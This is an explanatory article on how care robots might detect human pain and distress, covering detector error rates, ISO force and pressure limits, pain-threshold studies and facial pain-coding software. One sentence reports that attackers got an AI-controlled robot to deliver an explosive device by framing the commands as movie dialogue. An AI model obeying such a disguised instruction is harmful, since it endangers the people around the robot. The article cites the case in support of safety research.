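# Detecting human pain and distress so that robots can avoid causing harm

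## Why a rule against harming people depends on perceiving harm

Harm detection in robotics means giving a robot a way to tell when a person near it or in its grip is in pain, frightened or injured. It matters mainly for embodied AI, which acts on the physical world through a body such as a robot arm, a humanoid or a driverless car. Pain researchers, psychologists who study emotion and safety engineers have worked on parts of the problem. They disagree about what the robot should perceive and whether its safety should depend on perceiving the person's state at all.

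Isaac Asimov's fictional robots had to obey a law against injuring human beings. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford have recently revived that law as a design principle for AI-enabled robots. In *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), Penn Engineering's account of their paper, they stress that harm depends on context. It is fine to pour hot water into a mug, for example, but not onto someone's hand.

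Suppose a robot is helping a frail woman out of bed, and its makers have given it the rule "stop if you are hurting them", which it obeys without fail. As it turns her to sit on the edge of the mattress, its arm presses on her arthritic left shoulder. The robot stops if she cries out and it has a microphone and a program that recognises cries. But if she only stiffens and holds her breath, and nothing in its sensors or software responds to that, it keeps turning her. Making the robot more obedient would not prevent this, because it already stops whenever it detects that it is hurting her.

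The robot's harm detector is the sensors and software that make this judgement. The makers wrote "if you are hurting them, stop", but the robot executes "if the detector reports harm, stop", and the two instructions agree only where the detector is right. Let *s* be the share of harmful events that the detector reports, and *r* the share of those reports after which the robot stops. The rule then protects people in *s* × *r* of harmful events. Work on making AI systems follow their instructions can raise *r*, and much remains to be done. For example, the Penn group cites a case in which attackers got a chatbot to deliver an explosive device by framing their instructions as movie dialogue. But *r* cannot exceed 1, so the rule cannot protect people in more than *s* of harmful events. If the detector reports only half of them, even a perfectly obedient robot will not stop for the other half.

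Even if the woman reports her pain promptly, the robot's arm has already begun to press, so the rule can shorten her pain but not prevent it from starting.

### Pain, distress and injury

"Hurting" in ordinary speech runs several things together, and a detector has to be a detector of something in particular.

The usual starting point for defining pain is the definition of the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), which a task force revised in 2020. *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) defines pain as an unpleasant experience, both sensory and emotional, that either is linked to actual or potential damage to tissue or resembles an experience that is. The resemblance clause means that a person can be in pain with no damaged tissue. According to the notes to the definition, pain is different from nociception, the nervous system's activity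 in response to a noxious stimulus, and should not be inferred from the activity of sensory neurons alone.

The earlier wording, from 1979, referred to an experience "described in terms of" tissue damage. Critics objected that this favoured people who can describe their pain. The new notes state that someone who cannot communicate may still be in pain, and that speech is only one of several ways of expressing it. This matters for a robot in a care home, because some of the people it lifts will have advanced dementia, and a detector that relies on spoken complaints would miss their pain.

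Distress here means a person's pain, fear or marked discomfort, whether or not it shows. Machine safety engineers work with the concept of injury, which means damage to the body. The International Organization for Standardization's general standard *Safety of machinery* (2010) defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. On a plain reading, this definition of harm excludes pressure on an arthritic shoulder that hurts badly but leaves no mark.

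Injury and distress often occur separately. A man with nerve damage from diabetes may have no feeling in his feet. If a robot drags his heel across the bed frame and tears the skin, he may go on chatting, and even a very good distress detector would miss the injury. Distress can also occur without injury. After a knee operation, a physiotherapist may bend the joint further than the patient would like. The patient grimaces and groans, but the exercise doesn't damage the tissue, and it helps the knee regain its range of motion. A robot that stopped the exercise at every grimace would leave the patient with a stiff knee. People can also feel fear without pain or injury, as when a person held securely in a hoist is terrified of falling.

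So whoever writes the rule has to decide what the robot should stop for. Because the rule says "you", the robot also has to tell whether it is causing the pain. The woman may have slept badly and be in pain before the robot touches her. A detector can report that pain correctly without showing whether the robot is causing it. Determining the cause would take some comparison of her state before and after the arm moved.

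### Limits, foresight and noticing

Detecting distress is only one way to protect a person whom a robot is lifting, and it is the last to come into play because the distress has already begun. Designers can also build in fixed physical limits, such as weaker motors, padded arms, and a cap on speed. They may choose a limit by measuring the force at which volunteers begin to feel pain, but once it is set, the robot needs no information about the person it is lifting. The robot or its designers can also predict hazards, such as a planned arm path that crosses a drip line, a cup of hot tea on the blanket, or a shoulder problem noted in the person's care record. Predicting these hazards requires a good understanding of the scene and of what bodies can bear, but not the ability to read anyone's feelings.

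These protections fail in different cases. A force cap that suits most people may allow a press that is agonizing on an inflamed joint. Planning ahead can protect the woman's shoulder if someone has recorded the inflammation, but not if it began overnight. In that case, the robot can learn of it only from her reaction. Watching the man's face is useless because his heel is numb, but a camera pointed at his feet, or a limit on how hard the robot may drag his leg, could prevent damage to the skin.

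Alexander Robey, first author of the paper that Penn Engineering describes, says that shutting robots down at predefined limits was often enough in the past because designers could anticipate most of the risks. AI-run robots take in more kinds of input and move through less predictable places, so the group wants safety checks at several stages of the system, clearer rules, and training data that includes information about safety. These proposals are mainly about anticipating harm. To stop when someone is already hurting, a robot needs evidence that does not exist until it has begun to act.

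### A thousand transfers

How much a detector adds depends on its sensitivity, its specificity, and the base rate of distress. Sensitivity is the share of real distress events that the detector reports. Specificity is the share of distress-free cases in which it reports no distress. The base rate is the share of all cases that involve distress.

To illustrate the arithmetic with invented figures, suppose that 20 of 1,000 transfers out of bed are painful and that a pain detector has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

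| | Robot stops | Robot carries on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painful transfers | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Painless transfers | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All transfers | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The detector catches 18 of the 20 painful transfers. The 2 that it lets through are missed harms, also known as false negatives. It also interrupts 49 painless transfers, and these are false stops, or false positives. Of the 67 stops, then, 18 are justified, which is 27%. People who hear "90% and 95%" tend to expect something much better. The reason for the gap is that painless transfers outnumber painful ones by 49 to 1, so that a small error rate among them yields more stops than a high success rate among the painful ones. In general:

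share of stops justified = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

On a ward where 200 of 1,000 transfers hurt, the same detector would trigger 180 correct stops and 40 false ones, so 82% of stops would be justified. To get even half of the stops right at the original base rate, with sensitivity still at 90%, the designers would have to raise specificity from 95% to a little over 98%.

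Designers can usually raise sensitivity by having the detector respond to fainter signs of pain, but this lowers specificity, and the reverse is also true. A false stop can leave a frail person half standing with her weight on the robot's arm, and nurses who find that about three stops in four are groundless may begin to override them. The detector misses pain in only 2 of the 933 transfers where it raises no alarm, but those 2 are a tenth of all the painful transfers. Both may also involve the same woman, if she shows little when she is in pain, and the average sensitivity of 90% would then overstate how well the detector works for her.

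The figures above treat a whole transfer as one decision. A detector that judges once a second for a minute makes sixty decisions. If each had 95% specificity and the errors were independent, only about 5% of painless transfers would pass without a false stop. To keep the rate in the table, the detector would need a specificity of roughly 99.9% per second. Real errors cluster, so fewer transfers would have false stops than this calculation implies, but a specificity measured on single images still doesn't apply directly to a robot that watches continuously.

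### Whether the robot has to be moved

Some psychologists think people have an innate tendency to stop hurting someone who shows distress. Various social animals break off an attack when the opponent shows submission, and the psychologist James Blair proposed in the 1990s that humans have a similar brake, the violence inhibition mechanism. *Neuro-cognitive Systems Involved in Morality* (Blair, Marsh and colleagues, 2006) describes how it should work. A sad or fearful expression raises bodily arousal, draws attention and activates the brainstem's response to threat, which usually makes the observer freeze. This can happen even if the observer does not understand that violence is going on. A child who repeatedly hits others and sees them cry comes to associate hitting with this unpleasant reaction, until even thinking about hitting is aversive. Blair's *Neurobiological basis of psychopathy*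 (2003) uses the same idea to explain why people with psychopathy are hard to socialise. On this account, a victim's distress does not punish them, so they do not learn from it.

The claim in this account most relevant to robots is that a person can read distress well and remain unaffected by it. *Putting cognition into sociopathy* (1995) reports that psychopaths do well on complex tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and want, but show no physiological arousal at cues of distress. Researchers now draw a similar contrast between cognitive empathy, which is inferring another's state, and affective empathy, which is sharing it. In *Psychophysiology of facial emotion recognition in psychopathy dimensions and oxytocin's role*, Ferreira-Nascimento, Freire and Prata (2025) find the literature mixed on whether psychopathy impairs cognitive empathy. Psychopathy is more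 generally associated with deficits in affective empathy.

Some evidence counts against Blair's later theory, which is commonly taken to predict that aggressive people perceive fearful faces poorly. Stein, Gehrer and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction on 65 imprisoned violent offenders and 60 controls in *Perception of emotional facial expressions in aggression and psychopathy*. In two of their four experiments, participants searched for an odd face among seven identical neutral ones. Both groups found the odd face faster when it was fearful than when it was neutral, and the data favoured no group difference in this effect by a factor of about 5 in one task and 16 in the other. The 21 offenders who met the cut-off for psychopathy showed no special deficit either. These results count against the idea that violence comes from failing to see fear. They don't rule out the other idea, that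 some people see fear and are not stopped by it, because the search tasks measured perception and not arousal or restraint.

In *Preventing antisocial robots*, Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argue that work on artificial empathy has focused on its cognitive side and on performing sympathy, and has neglected affect. This produces a machine that, like a sociopath, can read people but has nothing in it that makes their suffering matter. They argue that a robot needs an analogue of affective empathy, which it can have only if it is itself vulnerable. One of the group, the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, had outlined a mechanism with Kingson Man in 2019. As Crable describes it in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, programmers would make the system treat certain internal variables as its own "health" and work to keep them in balance, and harmful actions would upset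 that balance. Although a robot vacuum cleaner already does something similar for itself when it returns to its charging station, as *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) points out, extending this to other people is the hard step.

A later paper, *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025), tries to take that step and names eldercare among its intended settings. It starts from an agent that can suffer damage and can end up in states from which it never recovers. To avoid such states over a long period, the agent should preserve its empowerment, a measure of the options open to it. Other agents can widen or narrow those options, so protecting their ability to act often benefits the agent. Those that coordinate reliably with it may become part of what it models as itself. The paper offers a framework for reinforcement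 learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and reports no trial on a robot. Because this kind of care depends on mutual usefulness, the argument also looks weakest for someone as helpless as the woman in the bed. She can do little to widen the robot's future options, and if she is confused and moves unpredictably, she coordinates with it badly.

The rule "stop if you are hurting them" needs only detection and a dependable link from the detector to the motors. *Deficits in emotional cognition among individuals with conduct disorder* divides Blair's mechanism into perceiving distress and stopping movement, and an engineer can connect the two without giving the robot anything like a feeling. Affective empathy would matter more in situations that no rule covers. Jonas Kaplan, another member of the 2023 group, told Crable that a flexible system will also do bad things its makers did not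 anticipate, which is a fair point against relying on rules alone. But a vulnerable robot that fails to register the stiffened shoulder will not be affected by it either, so both designs have the ceiling *s*.

A mechanism that only stops an action when it detects distress would not be enough for people or robots. The philosopher Shaun Nichols objected that Blair's early model could not explain judgements of wrong, because a natural disaster that hurts people is bad but not morally wrong. Nichols proposed that people also hold norms against harming others, and that among adults these norms sometimes permit harming a child for the child's long-term good. Blair and colleagues see no need for such norms. They argue that, in the child's case, the observer weighs the present distress against the expected benefit. A robot assisting with a stiff knee would have to do the same weighing, or have a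 therapist do it beforehand.

### Doubts about reading the person

All this assumes that distress can be detected from outside, which there are serious reasons to doubt. According to the IASP's notes, pain is always a personal experience. While the task force was at work, the philosopher Peter Singer and two colleagues wrote to it that the old definition confused being in pain with how to tell that someone is in pain. Raja and colleagues report that the three suggested adding a list of verbal, physiological, behavioural or neural signs to accompany the definition. On this view, the signs are evidence of pain rather than the pain itself. In a review of research on facial expressions, Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues raise a related doubt about emotions in general.

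A detector with known error rates can be worth having even if it never gives certainty, and nurses act on a patient's wince without proof. But the doubt does call the error rates into question. To say that 20 transfers in the example were painful, somebody had to decide which ones, by asking the patients or by watching them. If they asked, patients who cannot answer were probably not counted. If they watched, the detector's scores show how well it agrees with observers, who can be wrong.

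Safety engineers have their own reason not to rely on such a device. ISO (2003), which the 2010 standard incorporated, puts inherently safe design ahead of every other measure because features of the machine itself are likely to keep working, whereas "even well-designed safeguarding may fail or be violated". Inherently safe design removes a hazard or reduces its risk through how the machine is made. Safeguards deal with the risks that remain, followed by instructions and warnings. A harm detector that halts the robot is a safeguard. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014) applies the same approach to personal care robots, including those that physically assist people, and the final draft of its replacement, ISO's *Robotics*, states safety requirements in terms of the conditions of physical contact between robot and person.

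For the woman in the bed, this means a robot arm too weak and soft to break a bone, whatever the detector reports. The detector would still miss 2 of the 20 transfers, but the arm would limit the harm in those 2. It would also give some protection to the man with the numb heel, which reading his face could not do.

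## What force and speed limits can secure without reading the person

The designers of a weak, padded robot arm still have to decide how weak and how slow it should be. Factory engineers faced this problem before the makers of care robots did, because they wanted robots to work beside people without a fence. Their main answer is power and force limiting, which allows the robot to touch a person only if the force and pressure of the contact stay below a limit for that part of the body.

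ISO (2016) published the first table of such limits in ISO/TS 15066, a specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists the four ways of working that the specification covers. The robot can stand still while a person is close, follow a person's guiding hand, keep its distance, or limit its force. Only force limiting suits a robot that turns a frail woman in bed, because the robot can't do its job while standing still or keeping away, and she can't guide it.

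### From a pain limit to a permitted speed

The table has limits for 29 body locations. For clamping, the 2016 force limit is 130 N on the middle of the forehead, 160 N on the forearm muscle and 210 N on the shoulder joint. The shoulder limit is roughly the weight of a 21 kg load.

In clamping, or quasi-static contact, the robot traps a body part and keeps it from recoiling. In an impact, or transient contact, the body part can move away after the blow. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (2024) explains that people can tolerate a higher force when it is brief, and that the force limits for impact are twice those for clamping.

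Each spot also has a pressure limit, because a narrow edge starts to hurt at a lower force than a broad pad. In *Human-Robot Collaboration*, Behrens and Pliske (2019) explain that the permitted force for a small contact is the pressure limit multiplied by the contact area. This force grows with the area until it reaches the force limit. The shoulder joint has a pressure limit of 160 N/cm² and a force limit of 210 N. If the pressure is even, a contact of 1 cm² may press with up to 160 N, and any contact larger than about 1.3 cm² may press with up to 210 N.

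For an impact, the engineer then has to turn the force into a speed. The method, which *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) sets out, treats the body part as a spring of stiffness *k*. By the time the spring pushes back with force *F*, it has absorbed the energy

E = F² ÷ 2k

The method also assumes that the robot and the body part do not bounce apart, and that all the energy of their relative motion goes into the body part. At a relative speed *v*, that energy is

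E = ½μv², where 1/μ = 1/m + 1/M

Here *m* is the effective mass of the body part, and *M* is half the mass of the robot's moving parts plus the mass of anything it carries. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted speed:

v = F ÷ √(μk)

Suppose the robot swings into someone's upper arm. The clamping limit on the muscle there is 150 N, and the impact limit is twice that, 300 N. Using round figures for illustration, assume the upper arm has a stiffness of 30,000 N/m and an effective mass of 3 kg, and the robot has 20 kg of moving parts and no payload. Then μ is about 2.3 kg, the upper arm may absorb 1.5 joules, and the robot may move at about 1.1 m/s. The permitted speed is proportional to the force limit, so for someone who starts to feel pain at a quarter of the force, the robot would have to slow to under 0.3 m/s.

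*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) points out that a softer body part allows a higher speed. In the scheme above, the permitted speed also rises in proportion to the contact area until the force limit applies. Rounded edges therefore let a robot work faster and make contact more comfortable for the person.

The calculation is rough. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), counting half the robot's mass leads to forces above the limits when the robot is heavy, and the method suits only blunt shapes. So engineers also measure the contact, using a method described in ISO/PAS 5672 (ISO, 2023). The tester puts a device with force and pressure sensors where the body part would be, lets the robot run into it, and compares the readings with the table. This method doesn't cover friction, shearing or falls, all of which matter when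 a robot slides someone across a sheet.

A slow robot can crush as hard as a fast one if its motors keep pushing, so limiting speed alone does not prevent clamping injuries. The controller also has to limit force, for instance by estimating it from the motor currents and stopping the robot when the estimate is too high. This works without observing the person, but engineers have to show that it is dependable, which they grade by performance level.

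### The move into ISO 10218

ISO (2025) moved most of the specification's requirements into a new edition of ISO 10218-2, its standard for industrial robot applications. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), force limiting became a binding requirement in clause 5.14.6. The table of limits went into Annex M, which is informative, so the numbers are still guidance, as they were in 2016. The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot" because engineers can only validate a whole application. For example, an arm that is harmless with a sponge in its gripper may be dangerous with a screwdriver.

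This standard does not cover the woman in the bed. ISO wrote it for workplaces where only working adults are present, and excluded healthcare and the lifting or transporting of people. Non-medical care robots come under ISO 13482 instead. Their makers can still use the factory limits, and ISO said in 2016 that the principles could be useful elsewhere in robotics. The limits may change, however. *Collaborative Safety*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, shows that work on a separate ISO document about biomechanical thresholds began in June 2025.

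### The volunteers behind the numbers

The pressure limits for clamping come from a University of Mainz study funded by DGUV, the German social accident insurance, and summarised in DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*. The researchers pressed a small probe with steadily rising force against 29 spots on 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, who pressed a button when the pressure became painful. Thresholds varied widely. On the chewing muscle the median was 15 N, but a tenth of the volunteers felt pain at 9 N or less and another tenth only at 26 N or more. The 12,047 measurements left 16 small bruises. DGUV concludes that the pain threshold is a safe limit for healthy people, but warns that the results "cannot readily be transferred to sick people".

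*A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske et al., 2022) reports that the pressure limits correspond to the 75th percentile of healthy volunteers' pain thresholds. At a press exactly on the limit, about three quarters of the volunteers would therefore already have been in slight pain. Such a limit keeps pain mild for most people but does not prevent it.

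The force limits have weaker support. Behrens and colleagues call them preliminary because they come from unverified figures in older literature. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* describes them as limits for the onset of injury, although engineers often present the whole table as pain thresholds.

Researchers at Kyung Hee University in South Korea have since tested their own volunteers. For *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (2019), Park, Han and colleagues pressed a probe against 15 spots on 90 men aged 20 to 50. The men had to stop the test at 4 to 5 on a ten-point pain scale, which the researchers compared to half the peak pain of shutting a toe in a door. For *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (2022), Han, Park and colleagues tested all 29 spots on 40 healthy men aged 20 to 29, and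 kept pressing after the first pain until the men could bear no more. The table lists some of the 75th percentiles from both studies beside the 2016 clamping limits.

| Spot | Force limit (N) | Pain onset, Han and colleagues (N) | Most bearable, Han and colleagues (N) | Pressure limit (N/cm²) | Pain threshold, Park and colleagues (N/cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 130 | 111 | 413 | 130 | 124 |
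| Shoulder joint | 210 | 45 | 255 | 160 | 93 |
| Back of the hand (non-dominant) | 140 | 96 | 460 | 190 | 234 |
| Thigh muscle | 220 | 87 | 261 | 250 | 94 |

On the back of the hand, the pressure limit is stricter than Park's result requires. At the shoulder, however, 95% of Park's men had stopped the test by 137 N/cm², well below the limit, even though their instructions allowed them to continue after they first felt pain. In Han's study, pain began below the force limit at 28 of the 29 spots.

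The probes may explain some of these gaps. In *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, Lucas, Behrens and colleagues (2026) pressed three square aluminium probes against the arms of 11 men aged 23 to 58. Just above the elbow, pain began on average at 20 N with a 7 mm probe, 64 N with a 14 mm probe and 32 N with a 24 mm probe. The widest probe should have needed the most force to cause pain, and the group does not yet know why it didn't. Mainz used the 14 mm size, so the pressure limits may rest on a probe that needs unusually high force to cause pain, though a study of 11 men is too small to establish this.

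To test impacts, Behrens and colleagues swung a padded or metal-tipped pendulum at volunteers who wore sleep masks and headphones so that they would not tense up beforehand. The study included 112 healthy people of working age across all its tests. For blunt contacts, the impact threshold was 1.1 to 2.7 times the clamping threshold, depending on the spot on the body, so an impact limit set at twice the clamping limit is too high for some spots. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* reports a similar pendulum test on the upper arms and thighs of 37 men aged 19 to 32, in which a narrow edge generally hurt at a lower force than a rounded surface.

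Several of these researchers would like looser limits. Han and colleagues propose setting them at the most pain people can bear, because their trial found no serious skin damage and faster robots are more productive. Behrens and colleagues note that bruising or swelling starts at about three times the force at which pain begins, and they want a discussion about limits based on the onset of injury. Looser limits may be reasonable for a fit worker who gets an occasional bump, but they would be bad for a patient whom a robot handles several times a day.

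### Children, the very old and the ill

None of these studies tested a young child or anyone over 67, and the three samples from Kyung Hee included no women. The researchers also screened out illness. Han and colleagues excluded anyone with diabetes, high blood pressure, a musculoskeletal disease or a metal joint, all of which are common on the wards where a care robot would work. A robot that helps someone sit up may well have to support the neck, but the doctors advising Behrens and colleagues ruled out tests on the neck muscle as too risky. The group instead estimated the neck limits by multiplying those for the temple by 1.2.

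The evidence is mixed on whether age itself makes people easier to hurt. Lucas and colleagues cite several studies in which older people had lower pressure pain thresholds, but age had only a minor effect in the Mainz study, and Park's men over 30 had higher thresholds than the younger ones. *Sex and age differences in mechanical, thermal and wetness perception* (Martini, Ortis and colleagues, 2026) compared 34 people aged 18 to 30 with 17 aged 50 to 70. The older group's threshold was about 20% lower at the heel and 18% higher at the base of the spine. Women's thresholds averaged about 16 N/cm² lower than men's. But the older group was healthy and had an average age of 55, so we can infer little from these results about a woman of 88.

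The evidence is clearer that painful conditions make people more sensitive to pressure. *Subjects with Knee Osteoarthritis Exhibit Widespread Hyperalgesia to Pressure and Cold* reports that people with osteoarthritis of the knee are unusually sensitive to pressure in many parts of the body. *Current Concept of Quantitative Sensory Testing and Pressure Pain Threshold*, a review on neck, shoulder and back pain, reports that patients with worse pain or disability tend to hurt at lower pressures. It also found no reliable reference values for distinguishing normal from abnormal thresholds, so designers have no known factor by which to divide the factory limit.

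The limits assume, as Park and colleagues state, that pressure too weak to hurt is also too weak to injure. For people with brittle bones or very thin skin, the margin between pain and injury may be much smaller than threefold, and none of these studies measured it. The assumption fails where feeling is lost. Martini and colleagues describe pressure ulcers as the result of sustained pressure, and a person who cannot feel that pressure does not shift position. The volunteers were pressed only briefly, so their results cannot show whether a cuff at a quarter of the limit is safe for an hour.

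*A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) cites crash tests by Paez-Granados and Billard that assess injury risks when service robots hit adults and children. Such tests can help designers prevent fractures, but they do not show when a child begins to feel pain.

### An arthritic shoulder, under the limit

Suppose the robot's padded arm presses on the woman's left shoulder with 100 N as it turns her in bed. That is less than half of the 210 N limit, so an inspector who measured the force would pass it. But three quarters of the healthy men in their twenties in Han's study felt pain there at about 45 N or less. Her joint is also inflamed, so the press very probably hurts her.

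A robot lifting a 60 kg person has to support a good part of her weight, which is about 590 N, so a 40 N cap on its total force would be too low. A broad sling would spread that load over many spots and keep the force at each one under a low cap.

Even then the robot can hurt her without pressing hard anywhere. To help her dress, it holds her forearm in a soft cuff and raises her arm. If the cuff is 45 cm from the shoulder and pushes upwards with 40 N, a quarter of the forearm limit, it produces a torque of 18 newton-metres at the shoulder. Holding up the arm's own weight takes perhaps 8 newton-metres, and the other 10 turn the stiff joint past the angle at which it hurts. The table limits force and pressure only where the robot touches her. Her skin is comfortable there, but her shoulder, nearly half a metre away, hurts. Moving more slowly would not prevent this, because the arm would end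 up in the same position.

A designer who knows about the shoulder can also limit the angle or the torque, and a therapist could set both limits for each patient. But neither limit would suit the patient on the morning after the joint flares up.

### What is left for a detector

Force and speed limits work best against hard blows and crushing, and they leave healthy adults a fair margin before injury. A care robot needs lower limits than a factory robot, though nobody has measured how much lower they should be for very old people.

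Some of the harms that force and speed limits miss can be prevented without a distress detector. A timer can end a long press before it damages numb skin, and better support can prevent a fall. A detector is needed for pain that depends on the person's condition at that moment, such as a joint that hurts to bend or a fresh bruise under a sleeve. It is also needed for fear, which has no force threshold. An arm that sweeps past someone's face at a permitted speed can terrify them without touching them.

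## Reading pain from the face

Most research on automatic pain detection uses video of the face. A camera doesn't have to touch the person, and people with dementia make much the same facial movements in pain as other people do. If a robot's arm presses on a woman's inflamed shoulder and she makes no sound, her face may still change.

### Six movements and one score

Researchers describe such changes with the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It breaks an expression into action units, each the visible effect of one muscle or a small group of muscles. Prkachin and Hammal (2021), in *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior*, explain that trained observers look for 44 of these movements and grade most from 1 (a trace) to 5 (the maximum). They cite a review of 37 studies in which a few movements reliably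 distinguished pain from no pain, in people with and without cognitive impairment.

Prkachin and a colleague, Patricia Solomon, combined most of that handful into the Prkachin and Solomon Pain Index (PSPI), which runs from 0 to 16:

PSPI = AU4 + max(AU6, AU7) + max(AU9, AU10) + AU43

| Action unit | Movement | Range | Example face |
|---|---|---|---|
| AU4 | Brow lowers | 0–5 | 2 |
| AU6 | Cheeks rise | 0–5 | 3 |
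| AU7 | Eyelids tighten | 0–5 | 1 |
| AU9 | Nose wrinkles | 0–5 | 0 |
| AU10 | Upper lip rises | 0–5 | 2 |
| AU43 | Eyes close | 0 or 1 | 1 |

The example face scores 2 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 8. AU6 and AU7 come from two parts of the same muscle around the eye, and AU9 and AU10 come from neighbouring muscles that lift the lip and nose. The formula takes only the stronger movement of each pair, so it doesn't count one squeeze of the eyes twice. It leaves out the open mouth, which the 37 studies also linked to pain. Someone sleeping peacefully scores 1 because closed eyes add a point even without pain.

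PSPI measures how strongly a face shows pain, not how much the person hurts. *Unobtrusive Pain Monitoring in Older Adults with Dementia* (Rezaei, Moturu and colleagues, 2021) analyses tests on about 130 shoulder patients. The average correlation between PSPI and an observer's rating was 0.65 to 0.68, but only 0.31 to 0.34 with the patients' own ratings, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation and 0 is none. The researchers count a PSPI score of 2 or more as pain, mainly because that cut-off fitted the observers' ratings.

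### Two ways to get from video to a score

Coding facial expressions by hand is far too slow for a robot. *Automatic Coding of Facial Expressions of Pain* (Lautenbacher, Hassan and colleagues, 2022) reports that a minute of video can take two hours to code, and that coders first need about 100 hours of training.

*Problems of video-based pain detection in patients with dementia* (Kunz, Seuss and colleagues, 2017) describes how software can detect pain from video of a face. For each frame, the program finds the face, locates the eyes, nose and corners of the mouth, and rotates and rescales the picture so that every face has the same position and size. It then measures how far key points have moved and detects which wrinkles have appeared. It uses these measurements to estimate the strength of each action unit, and applies written rules to decide whether the pattern amounts to pain.

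Other systems skip the action units. Their developers train a neural network on many faces with known pain scores, and the network learns to predict the score directly from the picture.

The main advantage of detecting action units first is that people can check the result. If the program reports a lowered brow and raised cheeks, a nurse can check the recording for those movements, and an engineer investigating a false stop can find out which measurement was wrong. A network that learns to score pain directly gives only a number. Engineers can draw a heat map of the parts of the picture that most affected the score, but a bright patch around the mouth doesn't show which mouth movement affected it. However, Lautenbacher and colleagues found that FaceReader, a leading commercial program, detected only about a third of the action units that human coders had marked.

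Learning pain directly is often more accurate, because errors in the separate action units don't add up and the network can use details that the formula ignores. Rezaei and colleagues cite an earlier study in which predicting PSPI directly worked better than predicting the action units and adding them up. But direct learning isn't always better. *ReMiX-MAE* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a network's learned features against a set of action units and PSPI on videos of chronic pain patients. With five pain levels, classification was correct for 30% of videos using the learned features and 25% using the action-unit set. With three levels, the action-unit set was slightly ahead, at 47% to 45%.

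Rezaei and colleagues combine the two designs by training one network to predict both PSPI and the action units. When they trained it on PSPI alone, it did worse on groups of people who weren't in its training data. Staff can check the action units it lists, but the network doesn't calculate its pain score from them, so the score and the list may not match.

### Shoulders, heat and electric shocks

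Most of these systems learned from a few video collections. The UNBC-McMaster archive shows 25 people with shoulder pain moving their arms, in 200 videos with 48,398 frames. Human coders scored every frame for PSPI. Neighbouring frames of the same person are almost identical, so the archive has less variety than the number of frames suggests. Strong expressions are also rare, with only about 18 frames scoring above 5 for every 1,000 scoring below 2.

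For BioVid, researchers filmed 90 healthy adults aged 20 to 65 while heating their skin to four painful levels. The labels record the heat, so a clip counts as painful even if the person's face did not move. Developers often use only the clips with no pain and those with the strongest heat, as *OpenAHBU* (2026), a toolkit for analysing facial behaviour, does. This simplifies the task, but a robot also has to deal with the levels in between.

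AI4Pain is a newer dataset recorded from 65 people with no history of chronic pain, who received electrical stimulation on the forearm and hand. The researchers set the low level at each person's pain threshold and the high level at the most that person would tolerate. The dataset has a fixed split of 41 people for training, 12 for validation and 12 for the final test, which makes it easier to compare systems.

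None of the three was made to represent people like the woman in the bed. A University of Regina collection comes much closer. The researchers filmed 102 older adults lying on a bed, and then while a physiotherapist helped them through movements meant to find painful areas. Coders scored 95 of them, 47 people living at home (average age 75) and 48 care home residents with severe dementia (average age 82). The videos are not public, for ethical reasons, so outside groups can't readily test their systems on them.

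### Comparing a face with itself

An older person's face can have a deep furrow between the brows at rest, which a program may misclassify as brow lowering (AU4). Human coders get used to each person's resting face. Rezaei and colleagues designed pairwise contrastive training (PwCT) to account for the resting face too, and developed it on the Regina and UNBC-McMaster videos.

The network takes in two pictures of the same person, a neutral reference and the current frame. Its first layer processes both, and the program subtracts one result from the other. The remaining layers use the difference to estimate how much PSPI and each action unit have risen. Since the reference has a PSPI of 0, the estimated rise is the current score. Averaging the estimates from five reference pictures reduces noise. Using pairs also helps when data is scarce, because 1,000 frames of one person yield almost 500,000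 pairs.

To check that the network was using the person's own face, the group trained another version on pairs that mixed different people. On single frames of people with dementia, this version's correlation with the human coders was 0.32, compared with 0.48 for the version trained on pairs showing the same person. For older people without dementia, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.58.

The "contrastive" part teaches the network to tell usable faces from other pictures. During training, it also sees faces that the group has flipped and warped until they no longer look like upright faces. Apart from a constant, each output of the network is

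output = |f| × |w| × cos θ

where *f* is the list of features that the network has extracted from the pictures, *w* is the list of weights for that output, and θ is the angle between them. Training pushes cos θ towards 0 for distorted pictures and away from 0 for real faces. This improved the results on people with dementia. However, an output near zero also means "no more pain than in the reference picture". If a garbled image of the woman's face has this effect, the robot would carry on as though she were comfortable. A robot would need a separate signal for a face that it cannot read.

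The table shows how closely the scores from PwCT and a second human coder correlate with the main coders' PSPI scores. For the longer periods, the group used the highest score in each stretch of video.

| | Single frame | 1 second | 5 seconds | 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PwCT, people with dementia | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| PwCT, older people without dementia | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
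| Second coder, people with dementia | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Second coder, older people without dementia | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

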